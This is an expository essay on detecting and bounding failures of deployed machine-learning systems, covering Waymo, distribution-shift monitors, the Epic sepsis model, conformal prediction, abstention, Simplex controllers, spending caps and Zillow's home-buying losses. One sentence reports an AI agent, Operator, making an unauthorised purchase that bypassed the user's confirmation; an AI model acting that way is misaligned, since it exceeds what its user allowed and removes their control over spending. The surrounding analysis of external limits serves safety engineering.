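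In the first half of 2026, Waymo's taxis drove about 92 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Austin. At 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark, that is roughly 285 injury crashes avoided in six months. To cancel this benefit, a shared fault would have to cause nearly that many before Waymo corrected it, and no fault in the recalls caused close to that number. Even if the benchmark is too generous to Waymo and the true benefit is half as large, the case for replacing average drivers with the taxis on the same streets is strong. Waymo also cites a RAND model in which putting somewhat safer cars on the road early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones.

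That argument adds up injuries across everyone, but the people harmed by a particular fault may not be the ones who benefit. Taxis that avoid hundreds of crashes at intersections could still be more dangerous than human drivers to children getting off a bus. Blad's report on Waymo and schools describes an accident in January 2026, when one of the company's taxis struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If the model is right, the car reacted better than a person would have, but that doesn't settle whether 17 miles an hour was too fast there. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

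Waymo does not treat a good average as enough. It says its crash comparison isn't meant to show whether the cars are safe enough, and that it decides this before each release with a *safety case*, a structured argument that no unreasonable risk remains. It also recalled the school-bus software, although nobody had been hurt, after its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses. The recall report gives no figures for that comparison. Without a count of how many stopped buses the taxis met and how many they passed, parents in Austin cannot tell whether the taxis are better or worse than other drivers around school buses.

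## Whether failures can be detected in time

Waymo released its faulty school-bus software in late August 2025, and the first violation it knows of came about a month later. Developers can catch such a fault by testing for it before release, or by watching the system in use and reacting before the fault does much damage.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues divide stress tests into three kinds. The simplest breaks down the ordinary test score by subgroup, for example by sorting the pedestrian detector's errors by time of day. Developers can do this only for labelled groups, and combining labels soon makes the groups too small. Ten yes-or-no labels, such as night, rain and wheelchair, divide 10,000 test images into 1,024 combinations, or about ten images each if they are evenly spread.

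Another kind of test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way. Developers might photograph 2,000 scenes in snow, or add artificial snow to existing photographs. If the error rate rises from 1% to 12%, they know that snow is a problem, but they have learned nothing about fog. Artificial snow may also lack the glare of real snow. Accuracy on one such test may not predict accuracy on another. Jordan's image classifiers, for example, had accuracy on drawings that barely predicted their accuracy on oddly placed objects.

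Developers can also test pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, as the researchers did when they photographed the same moles with and without ink. Suppose they digitally darken the pedestrians' coats in 1,000 images, and the detector gets 950 right before the change and 950 right after it. Although the average is the same, comparing the images pair by pair might show that the detector now misses 30 people it found before and finds 30 it missed, so the coat changed the answer in 60 images. The researchers in the pneumonia project could have tested their neural network this way, by changing "asthma" from no to yes in each record.

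Somebody still has to think to test for factors such as asthma or coats. A detector that misses the same person in both versions of a picture also passes a paired test, because its result doesn't change between them.

The same idea works for software updates. Developers can replay recorded scenes through the old and new versions and examine every scene in which the two act differently. They don't need to guess what might have gone wrong, but the recordings have to include a situation that triggers the fault. This method might have revealed Waymo's fault if the recordings had included enough stopped school buses.

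### Testing several retrained models

Stress-testing several retrained versions of a model can expose faults that depend on the random seed, provided the developers train enough versions. Suppose one training run in five produces a detector that is poor in snow. A developer who tests a single version has an 80% chance of seeing no problem. With ten versions, the chance of including at least one poor one is

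1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

and it takes 14 versions to reach 95%.

The developer can then release the version that did best in snow. Its score is partly luck, so the developer needs to test it again on images that weren't used to choose it. Developers of large language models, however, can usually afford to repeat only the cheaper final stages of training.

### Monitoring inputs, outputs and outcomes

Once a system is in use, its operators can monitor the data going in, the answers coming out, and whether the answers were right.

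To monitor inputs, the delivery firm would record some properties of the test images, such as their brightness. Each week it would measure the same properties in the new images and raise an alarm if a statistical test found a difference too large to be chance. Nobody has to label the images, so the alarm can come within hours.

The firm can monitor outputs just as easily. It might notice that the share of images in which the detector reports a pedestrian has fallen from 12% to 8%. The detector could be missing people because the lenses are dirty, or fewer people could be about because the schools are on holiday. The firm could also track the detector's confidence scores, but these can be high even when the detector is wrong.

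Only labelled outcomes measure performance directly, and they are slow and expensive to collect. The firm would need people to check about 800 images to have an 80% chance of noticing that an error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In other fields, nobody can know the right answer until later, however much they pay. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a fraud discovered when a customer complains and a loan that goes bad months after the bank approved it. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

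Engineers therefore often watch the inputs as a substitute for performance, although, as Leest and colleagues note, the two are only weakly correlated.

### Alarms about harmless changes

With enough data, an input monitor will raise an alarm over trivial changes. Suppose the share of night images rises from 2.0% to 2.2% between two weeks with 100,000 images each. If the true share had not changed, a difference this large would occur less than once in 500 times, so a monitor using a standard statistical test would raise an alarm. But with the error rates used earlier (0.5% by day and 25% at night), the detector's overall error rate rises only from 0.99% to 1.04%.

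Large changes can be harmless too. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write the effect of a distribution shift as

fall in accuracy = E[(r − 1) × error]

Here E is the average over the old cases, where a case is an input and its right answer. The number r is how many times as common a case is in the new data as in the old, and error is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The term is zero when the model is right, so changes in how common cases are matter only for the cases the model gets wrong.

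A monitor that measures only how much the data has changed would treat two shifts of the same size alike, even if only one of them lowers accuracy. Suppose a model is right on cases of types A and B, which each make up 45% of the old data, and wrong on type C, which makes up the other 10%. If B shrinks to 15% and A grows to 75%, accuracy is still 90%. If B shrinks to 15% and C grows to 40% while A stays the same, accuracy drops to 60%, although 30% of the data has moved in both cases.

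Nguyen and colleagues tested 15 existing detectors on 14 real shifts. They classed half of the shifts as harmful because accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. On census data about who earns a high income, the shift raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 detectors still raised the alarm essentially every time.

The researchers built their own detector, CALD, for a recent kind of model that makes predictions from tables. CALD keeps a small set of old cases with known answers. When a new unlabelled batch arrives, it briefly retrains the last part of a copy of the model to stay right on the old cases while contradicting the model's predictions on the new ones. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and the loss on the old cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the copy can satisfy both aims and the loss falls. CALD first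 runs this procedure on 50 ordinary batches to learn the normal range of losses, then raises an alarm when a new batch produces a loss lower than nearly all of those.

The team ran CALD with two underlying models. With the better model for each shift, it detected at least 99% of the altered batches in six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% in the seventh. These figures overstate what a user could expect, because a user wouldn't know in advance which model would do better, and on hospital tissue images one of them detected only 19%. The team also chose a setting for each dataset using examples of the shift to be detected, so the method's guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover these results. They report that a fixed setting did about as well on average.

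CALD raised false alarms on fewer of the harmless shifts than competing methods did, but it still raised them on nearly every batch of bank-marketing data. In a separate experiment with one of the models, CALD raised an alarm only if the model's confidence had also dropped. This increased the average rate at which it correctly raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, and reduced detection of harmful shifts by only three points. However, an overconfident model could then prevent a true alarm.

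### Changes that leave the inputs alone

A false alarm wastes time, but it is worse when the right answers change and the inputs stay the same. Suppose a music service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave, and a rival launches a cheaper plan. Subscribers who listen every day used to stay, but now many of them leave. They still listen every day until they go, so the model receives the same inputs and makes the same predictions with the same confidence. The service can't detect the problem from anything it measures before the subscribers leave.

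Nguyen and colleagues simulated an extreme version by reassigning the right answers in each batch without changing the inputs. For comparison, they changed the mix of classes, for instance by including more high earners, while keeping each class as it was. In the table, 0.5 means CALD did no better than guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

| Data | Detection, no change | Detection, new mix of classes | Detection, new right answers | Accuracy lost with new right answers |
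|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 91 points |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |
| Covertype (forest types) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |

CALD usually detected the new mix of classes, which barely affected accuracy, but in nine of the ten datasets it missed the new right answers, which severely reduced accuracy. The exception was Covertype, where the way the researchers drew those batches slightly changed the inputs, and CALD detected that change.

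If two situations produce exactly the same inputs, everything computed from those inputs is also the same, so no detector, however clever, can tell the situations apart without some information about the right answers. Real changes rarely leave the inputs exactly the same, and a rival's cheaper plan might also alter how people listen, but nobody can count on that happening.

### Customers or the database

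An alarm about inputs also doesn't show what caused the change. Suppose recorded listening time suddenly drops at the music service that Leest and colleagues use as their main example. Subscribers may be losing interest, in which case more of them will leave. Or the database may have failed to match some subscribers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before. The monitor would show the same drop in both cases, but the first may require retraining the model and the second repairing the database.

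The cause also matters when estimating performance before the labels arrive. A common method, *importance weighting*, takes old cases with known answers and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. The researchers used it to estimate the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. The estimate was off by only 0.01 when subscribers' behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the database had failed, because the method treated active subscribers with a false zero like inactive ones with a true zero. Another method, which assumes a data fault, was off by 0.41 when behaviour had changed and by 0.05 when the database had failed.

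Leest and colleagues combine the two approaches. They take old labelled records, add the fault that the database is now introducing into new ones, reweight them to match the current customers, and score the model on the result. In this invented example, the share of new customers has risen from 20% to 50%, and the fault affects 40% of records.

| | Long-standing customers | New customers |
|---|---|---|
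| Accuracy with intact records | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy with damaged records | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy with 40% of records damaged | 86% | 68% |

Accuracy was originally 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. It is now 0.5 × 86% + 0.5 × 68% = 77%. Repairing the database would raise it to 80%, recovering three of the nine points lost. The other six were lost because of the new customers. Engineers can use this breakdown to decide which problem to work on first.

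In the experiments, combining the two usually gave the best estimates. When data were missing from the music service's records, estimates that assumed accuracy had not changed were off by 13.5 points on average. Reweighting alone cut that error to 4.9 points, and the combined method cut it to 3.0. But the researchers simulated the faults and assumed engineers had already identified them, which may be the harder task in practice.

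Their simulation of twelve weeks at the music service gives a fairer picture of what to expect. Labels arrived only after 37 days. In week 6 a failed match affected a large share of the records, and the method correctly indicated that fixing it would gain little. In week 8 the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, and the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance. The cause of the fall is unknown, but it was not the simulated faults, and only labels would have exposed this kind of failure.

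### Making a few labels go further

If some labels are unavoidable, the practical question is how few will do. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label most of the data and use a small number of true labels to correct its mistakes. The estimate is

error rate = A + (B − C)

where A is the error rate on the many cases, judged by the second model's labels. B is the error rate on the few cases that people have labelled, judged by the true labels, and C is the error rate on those same few cases, judged by the second model's labels.

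Suppose the second model labels 1,500 images, and the detector is wrong on 8% of them according to those labels. People supply the true labels for another 100 images, which the second model also labels. The detector is wrong on 12 of these by the true labels and on 9 by the second model's, with 8 images counted as errors by both. The second model's labels appear to understate the error rate by about three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%.

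The 100 human labels alone would have given 12%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and matching that with human labels alone would have taken nearly twice as many. If the second model is poor, the correction still keeps the estimate right on average, but the estimate is noisier. The researchers also use recent data to adjust how much weight the second model's labels get. If those labels are unrelated to the true ones, the best weight is zero and the method uses only the human labels.

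The other half of the method decides when to raise an alarm. A firm that ran an ordinary test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would have a 99% chance of at least one in 100 independent weeks. Zhang and colleagues instead use a *sequential test*, whose error margins are wide enough to hold at every moment simultaneously. It raises an alarm when

lower limit on average error since release > upper limit on original error + tolerance

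The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below a level the operator has chosen. The proof requires the human-labelled cases to be a random sample of what the system is currently receiving, but it needs no assumptions about the second model or how the data may change.

In one experiment, the researchers monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to its pictures, with one true label and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without labels never raised it. In a second experiment, they gave a small language model harder questions from step 200. Its average error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Better labelling models brought the alarm forward, to about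 step 450 with GPT-4.1.

The method is sound, but its gains were modest. It cut the delay by a fifth in the first experiment and an eighth in the second. Its default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would make the alarms even later.

Part of the delay comes from measuring the average error since release. Suppose a system's error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps, then jumps to 25%, and an increase of up to five percentage points is tolerated. Even if every label is available immediately, the average takes another 333 steps to pass 10%. If the fault had appeared after 100 steps, the average would have passed 10% in 33. A long good record therefore makes the monitor slower to react. The researchers chose the average because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration, and they mention other methods that test the current error rate.

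### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large independent check of the model, covering 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model scored a hospitalisation with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling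 in Intensive Care*, reports that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

For every 1,000 hospitalisations, roughly 70 involved sepsis and 180 triggered an alert. Only about 23 did both, so staff had to deal with more than 150 false alarms while the model missed about 47 cases of sepsis.

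Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more of the sepsis cases. The figure of 0.63 covers all possible thresholds, so a poor choice of threshold can't explain it.

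Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers had reported that the model caught only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. Since 183 is about 7% of all the hospitalisations with sepsis, both were probably describing the same patients. Whether finding 183 patients justifies thousands of false alarms depends on how much staff time each alarm takes and what staff would otherwise do with that time.

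In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis of its model wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, a proxy he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point adds little, yet it counts as a success if the record later shows sepsis.

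A monitor that watches for change would probably not have caught this, because it compares a system's current behaviour with a period when the system supposedly worked, and at Michigan there may never have been such a period. The hospital found the problem by checking the scores against its own patients' outcomes. Other hospitals needed to do the same, because results varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version with results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

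Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They set the threshold for each health system at the score that would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

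| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis case higher | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site and every threshold. Half of its correct warnings at Emory came at least 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and half of those at Oregon came at least 10.3 hours before, which often leaves enough time to act.

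The model still needs local checks. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the average across the four sites would not have shown this. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then (last row of the table). If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

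Even outcome labels can mislead once a system is in use. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched to the new version, and they had already been using alerts from the old one. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts reduced deaths.

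By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

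## Whether the harm from failures can be bounded

If a hospital can't count on noticing every fault in time, it can still try to limit the damage, either by making failures rarer or by making each one less harmful. Engineers usually describe risk as the product of the two:

expected harm per task = chance of a failure × average harm when one happens

To score an agent's safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the frequency of its violations by their average severity and subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent that commits minor violations on 4% of its tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits severe violations on 1%. Most firms would much prefer the first agent, so it makes sense to limit frequency and severity separately.

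A limit only on how often failures occur is hard to verify when the failures are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate from flight hours alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* limits how often a system misses the right answer by letting it give several answers when it is unsure. Suppose a model grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale and assigns a probability to each grade. Its developers want it to produce a set of grades that includes the right one at least 95% of the time. They proceed as follows:

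1. They collect 999 photographs that played no part in training, and specialists supply the right grade for each.
2. For each photograph, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right grade.
3. They sort the 999 scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.90.
4. For a new photograph, the set includes every grade whose score would be at most 0.90, which means every grade with a probability of at least 10%.

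A sharp photograph might get probabilities of 93%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0% for the five grades, so its set has one grade. A blurred photograph might get 40%, 30%, 18%, 8% and 4%, so its set has three grades.

The new photograph's score brings the total to 1,000. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, and no scores are tied, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. With this threshold, the set includes the right grade whenever that rank is 950 or lower, which has a chance of 950/1,000, or 95%.

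The argument does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model gets a higher threshold and produces larger sets. In the worst case it lists all five grades for everybody, which meets the target but is useless.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn. For a single sample of 999, the true rate will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.3%.

The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the system does much worse. If the set includes the right grade for 98% of nine tenths of the patients and for only 68% of the rest, the overall rate is

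0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%

The remaining tenth might be people with cataracts, whose photographs are cloudy. The developers could calculate a separate threshold for them only if they knew that cataracts mattered and had enough labelled photographs of such eyes.

A clinic can also misread what the guarantee covers. Suppose it acts automatically whenever the set contains a single grade, which happens for 60% of photographs, and 8% of those grades are wrong. For the other 40% of photographs, the set misses the right grade only 0.5% of the time. The overall miss rate is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 5%, which meets the guarantee, but the clinic is wrong in 8% of the cases where it acts automatically.

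### Certified abstention

A firm that wants to limit errors among the cases it acts on can have the system answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, and pass the other cases to a person. This is called *abstention*. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, examine how much data it takes to certify such a system's *precision*, the share of its answers that are right.

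To certify a precision of 90%, the developers fix the confidence threshold and run the system on fresh labelled cases. They count the cases it answers, n, and its errors among them, E. They grant the certificate only if

P(at most E errors in n answers, if the true error rate were 10%) ≤ 5%

A system that only just missed the target would then have at most a 5% chance of passing. A system can pass with 29 answers if it makes no errors, or with 179 answers if it makes at most 11.

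A good system can fail this test by bad luck. Priye and colleagues calculate that a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 answered cases to have an 80% chance of passing. If the firm wants a separate certificate for each of 50 tools or patient groups, each test has to be stricter, because there are 50 chances of a lucky pass. Each group then needs 450 answered cases, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, just inside the limit, each group needs 13,407, or about 670,000 in total, so the developers of a safe enough system may never have enough data to prove that it is safe.

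Certification also leaves many cases unanswered. Priye and colleagues measured how many in four kinds of work, using one model for each.

| Task | Success rate without abstaining | Share answered, 80% target | Share answered, 90% target | Share answered, 90% target for every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing software tools | 83% | 79% | 17% | 9% |
| Moderating comments | 89% | 100% | 97% | 85% |
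| Classifying skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 52% | 46% |
| Recommending items | 76% | 65% | 32% | 4% |

Raising the target from 80% to 90% barely affected comment moderation, but it made the agent that chose software tools refuse nearly all its tasks. The two models' success rates differ by only six percentage points, so the difference in effect probably also reflects how well their confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. When the scores separate them poorly, an agent has to refuse many tasks it would have done correctly to avoid a few failures.

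### When new cases differ from the old ones

Conformal prediction and certified abstention assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using models that identify what people want from a virtual assistant. When 30% of the requests were for things the assistant didn't handle, precision fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target.

The researchers could repair this by giving such requests more weight when setting the threshold. When they knew exactly how much more common these requests had become, precision rose to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the change, the system answered 68.7% of requests with 86.7% precision, which still missed the target. Out of 1,000 requests, that is roughly 30 wrong answers with the exact figures and 91 with the estimates.

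Reweighting cannot help if the requests look the same but the right answers have changed. One simulation of this turned some of the system's confident right answers into errors. When 5% of them were changed, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, with about half of the requests answered. At 10%, the system could not be certified and answered nothing. Refusing everything is safe, but it depends on somebody noticing the change and collecting new labels. A monitor that checked 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

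Robots have the same problem with unfamiliar tasks. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a failure alarm for robots whose software turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network predicts failures from the software's internal state and raises the alarm. The researchers then look for an alarm threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps two rates within chosen limits: the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm and the share of failures that the alarm catches in time.

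In 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, the procedure returned no threshold because none could be shown to meet both limits. In the other runs, both limits held on tasks like those used for calibration. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of those runs and the limit on missed failures in 57% to 90%. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantees for such tasks "hold only empirically".

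This result was still much better than that of a common conformal method, which always returned a threshold but kept false alarms within the limit in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar tasks. Some of the limits allowed false alarms on up to half of the successful attempts. The percentages are also rough because there were only 14 runs. A factory could use such an alarm to reduce accidents, but it couldn't treat the stated rates as a bound for new tasks.

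### Refusals in Thai eye clinics

When a system declines to answer, a person has to, and Thailand had too few specialists to do this. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, and the result could take ten weeks. Google's model detected signs of diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

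Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's model in 11 Thai clinics. They found that the model required better photographs than the clinics could always produce. Google had designed it to reject poor photographs to keep its answers accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images.

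Patients whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease.

Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million people. If a fifth of them had to see a specialist only because their photograph was poor, that would add roughly 540,000 appointments a year. Each specialist would have about 2,700 of these, or ten every working day, in addition to appointments with patients whose photographs showed disease.

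Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team stopped automatically referring patients whose photographs the system had rejected. Instead, eye specialists reviewed the photographs alongside the patients' medical records and decided whether a visit was necessary. This spared some patients the journey, although it still took specialists' time.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a trial in Thailand's national screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. This was sensible in a trial, but a permanent programme with the same rule would not reduce the number of images specialists have to read.

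The number of refusals also depends on who takes the photographs. The Hospitalist describes an American study in which 42.5% of the retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable. Screening worked better in specialist eye clinics, which had a trained photographer, than in primary care, where medical assistants took the pictures. Better lighting and training might therefore reduce refusals more cheaply than a better model would.

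Abstention replaces some wrong answers with delays, and delays can also do harm. If a patient has to make a second journey because the model abstained, and never makes it, they get no diagnosis. A developer who counts only the model's wrong answers will not count that as a failure.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Thai patients could wait for a person to take over, but the software in a moving vehicle may have only a fraction of a second to respond. One solution is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. Engineers combine a complex controller that they can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. The complex controller drives, while a monitor continually checks whether the simple one could still bring the vehicle to safety. If the next step might make that impossible, the monitor switches control to the simple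 controller.

Suppose the simple controller in a delivery van does nothing except brake. The van is travelling at v = 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by b = 5 metres per second every second. The monitor checks every t = 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the learned software accelerates as hard as the engine allows until the next check, at a = 2 metres per second every second. The van then needs

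v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)²/(2b) = 1.0 + 0.01 + 10.4 = 11.4 metres

to stop. The monitor can leave the learned software in control while the obstacle is further away than that, but must brake once it isn't. If it waited until the obstacle was 8 metres away, the van would still be moving at about 4.5 metres per second when it hit. Uber's test car made a worse version of this mistake in 2018, when its software detected an impending collision and then held off braking for a second.

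To bound the harm, engineers only need to know how hard the vehicle can accelerate, not what its learned software will do. This is much easier than proving that a large neural network always drives safely.

The calculation still depends on the sensors and the road. If rain reduces the braking to 3 metres per second every second, the van needs about 18 metres to stop, and a monitor set for a dry road would act too late. The firm could set it for a wet road all year, but then the van would often brake unnecessarily. An obstacle that moves, such as a child running into the road, needs an even larger margin.

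The simple controller also needs a safe state it can put the vehicle in. A van can stop in a side street, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller has to be able to fly it.

### Limits on what a system may do

Many AI agents work with money, files and messages, where a physical calculation such as braking distance can't bound the harm. Firms can still limit what such agents are able to do. Suppose a shop's payment system blocks an agent's refunds above €100. One wrong refund then costs at most €100, but a fault that repeats 10,000 times overnight could still cost €1 million. If the system also caps the agent's total refunds at €5,000 a day, the shop's daily losses from wrong refunds can't exceed that amount, whatever causes the fault. All copies of the agent have to share the cap, because otherwise 20 copies with the same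 fault could lose €100,000 a day. These limits mean that staff have to handle every large refund, and on a busy day some customers with valid claims will have to wait.

A limit on the harm an agent can do should not depend on the agent's own judgement. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Operator, an OpenAI agent, made an unauthorised purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation. A spending limit at the user's bank might not have prevented the purchase, but it would still have applied and capped the price.

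Restricting the conditions in which a system operates limits harm in a similar way. When Waymo took its taxis off freeways, passengers lost freeway routes, but faults that appear only on freeways could no longer hurt anyone. Such a restriction is only as reliable as the system's ability to recognise the conditions. A car can usually identify a freeway from a map, but it has to rely on its sensors to identify a flooded lane.

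Companies can limit the harm from a fault by releasing a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, a fault in the new version seriously harms one user in every 10,000 requests, and the company takes a day to notice and withdraw that version. A full release would harm about 1,000 people, but a release to 1% of users would harm about ten.

Releasing a new version to a small share of users first works less well for rare faults. If a fault harms a user once in every million requests, a small release that handles 100,000 requests a day would have to run for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of producing at least one case. A company that waits only a week has about an even chance of seeing nothing and releasing the fault to everybody. But a longer wait also leaves most users exposed for longer to any older fault that the new version fixes.

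### Zillow's unsold homes

The American property company Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold homes. To make a profit, it had to predict each home's resale price. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes but sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It had reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. In total, the business lost $422 million before tax that quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

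Zillow's results do not show how much of the error came from its pricing software and how much from staff decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the company struggled to judge the pandemic housing market and overpaid for homes.

The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home Zillow bought that quarter. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company was looking to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the average error was about 8% of the price. An 8% error on one home is not remarkable, but the total loss was large because so many of the errors went in the same direction.

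If the errors had instead been independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $40,000 per home, most would have cancelled out. The total for 9,680 homes would typically have been within a few million dollars of zero (40,000 × √9,680 is about $4 million). An 8% error shared by all the homes costs about $310 million. A good record on individual cases is little help in judging this danger, as with a fault shared by every taxi in a fleet.

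Sellers' choices can add to the problem even when the valuations are right on average. Suppose half of a company's offers are $40,000 too high and half are $40,000 too low, and that 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones. The company then overpays for the homes it actually buys by an average of

(0.6 × 40,000 − 0.2 × 40,000)/(0.6 + 0.2) = $20,000

Testing the valuations on all homes would show no bias, because the test would include homes whose owners rejected the company's offers. Whether this happened at Zillow is unknown, but any company that makes offers from uncertain valuations faces the same risk.

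A cap on the number of unsold homes would have limited Zillow's loss without requiring better forecasts. If Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold that quarter, the same average error would have cost about $95 million instead of $304 million. Under that cap, it would have turned away more than two thirds of the sellers it bought from. If home prices had risen faster than expected, it would also have given up the profit on those homes.

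Zillow could also have set a rule to stop buying when its homes began to sell for less than predicted. This would have interfered less with the business in good times, but the warning would have come late, since Zillow had to renovate and sell a home before it knew the true price. Zillow did stop signing new contracts in October, but National Mortgage Professional reports that the company cited a backlog of renovations and limited capacity.

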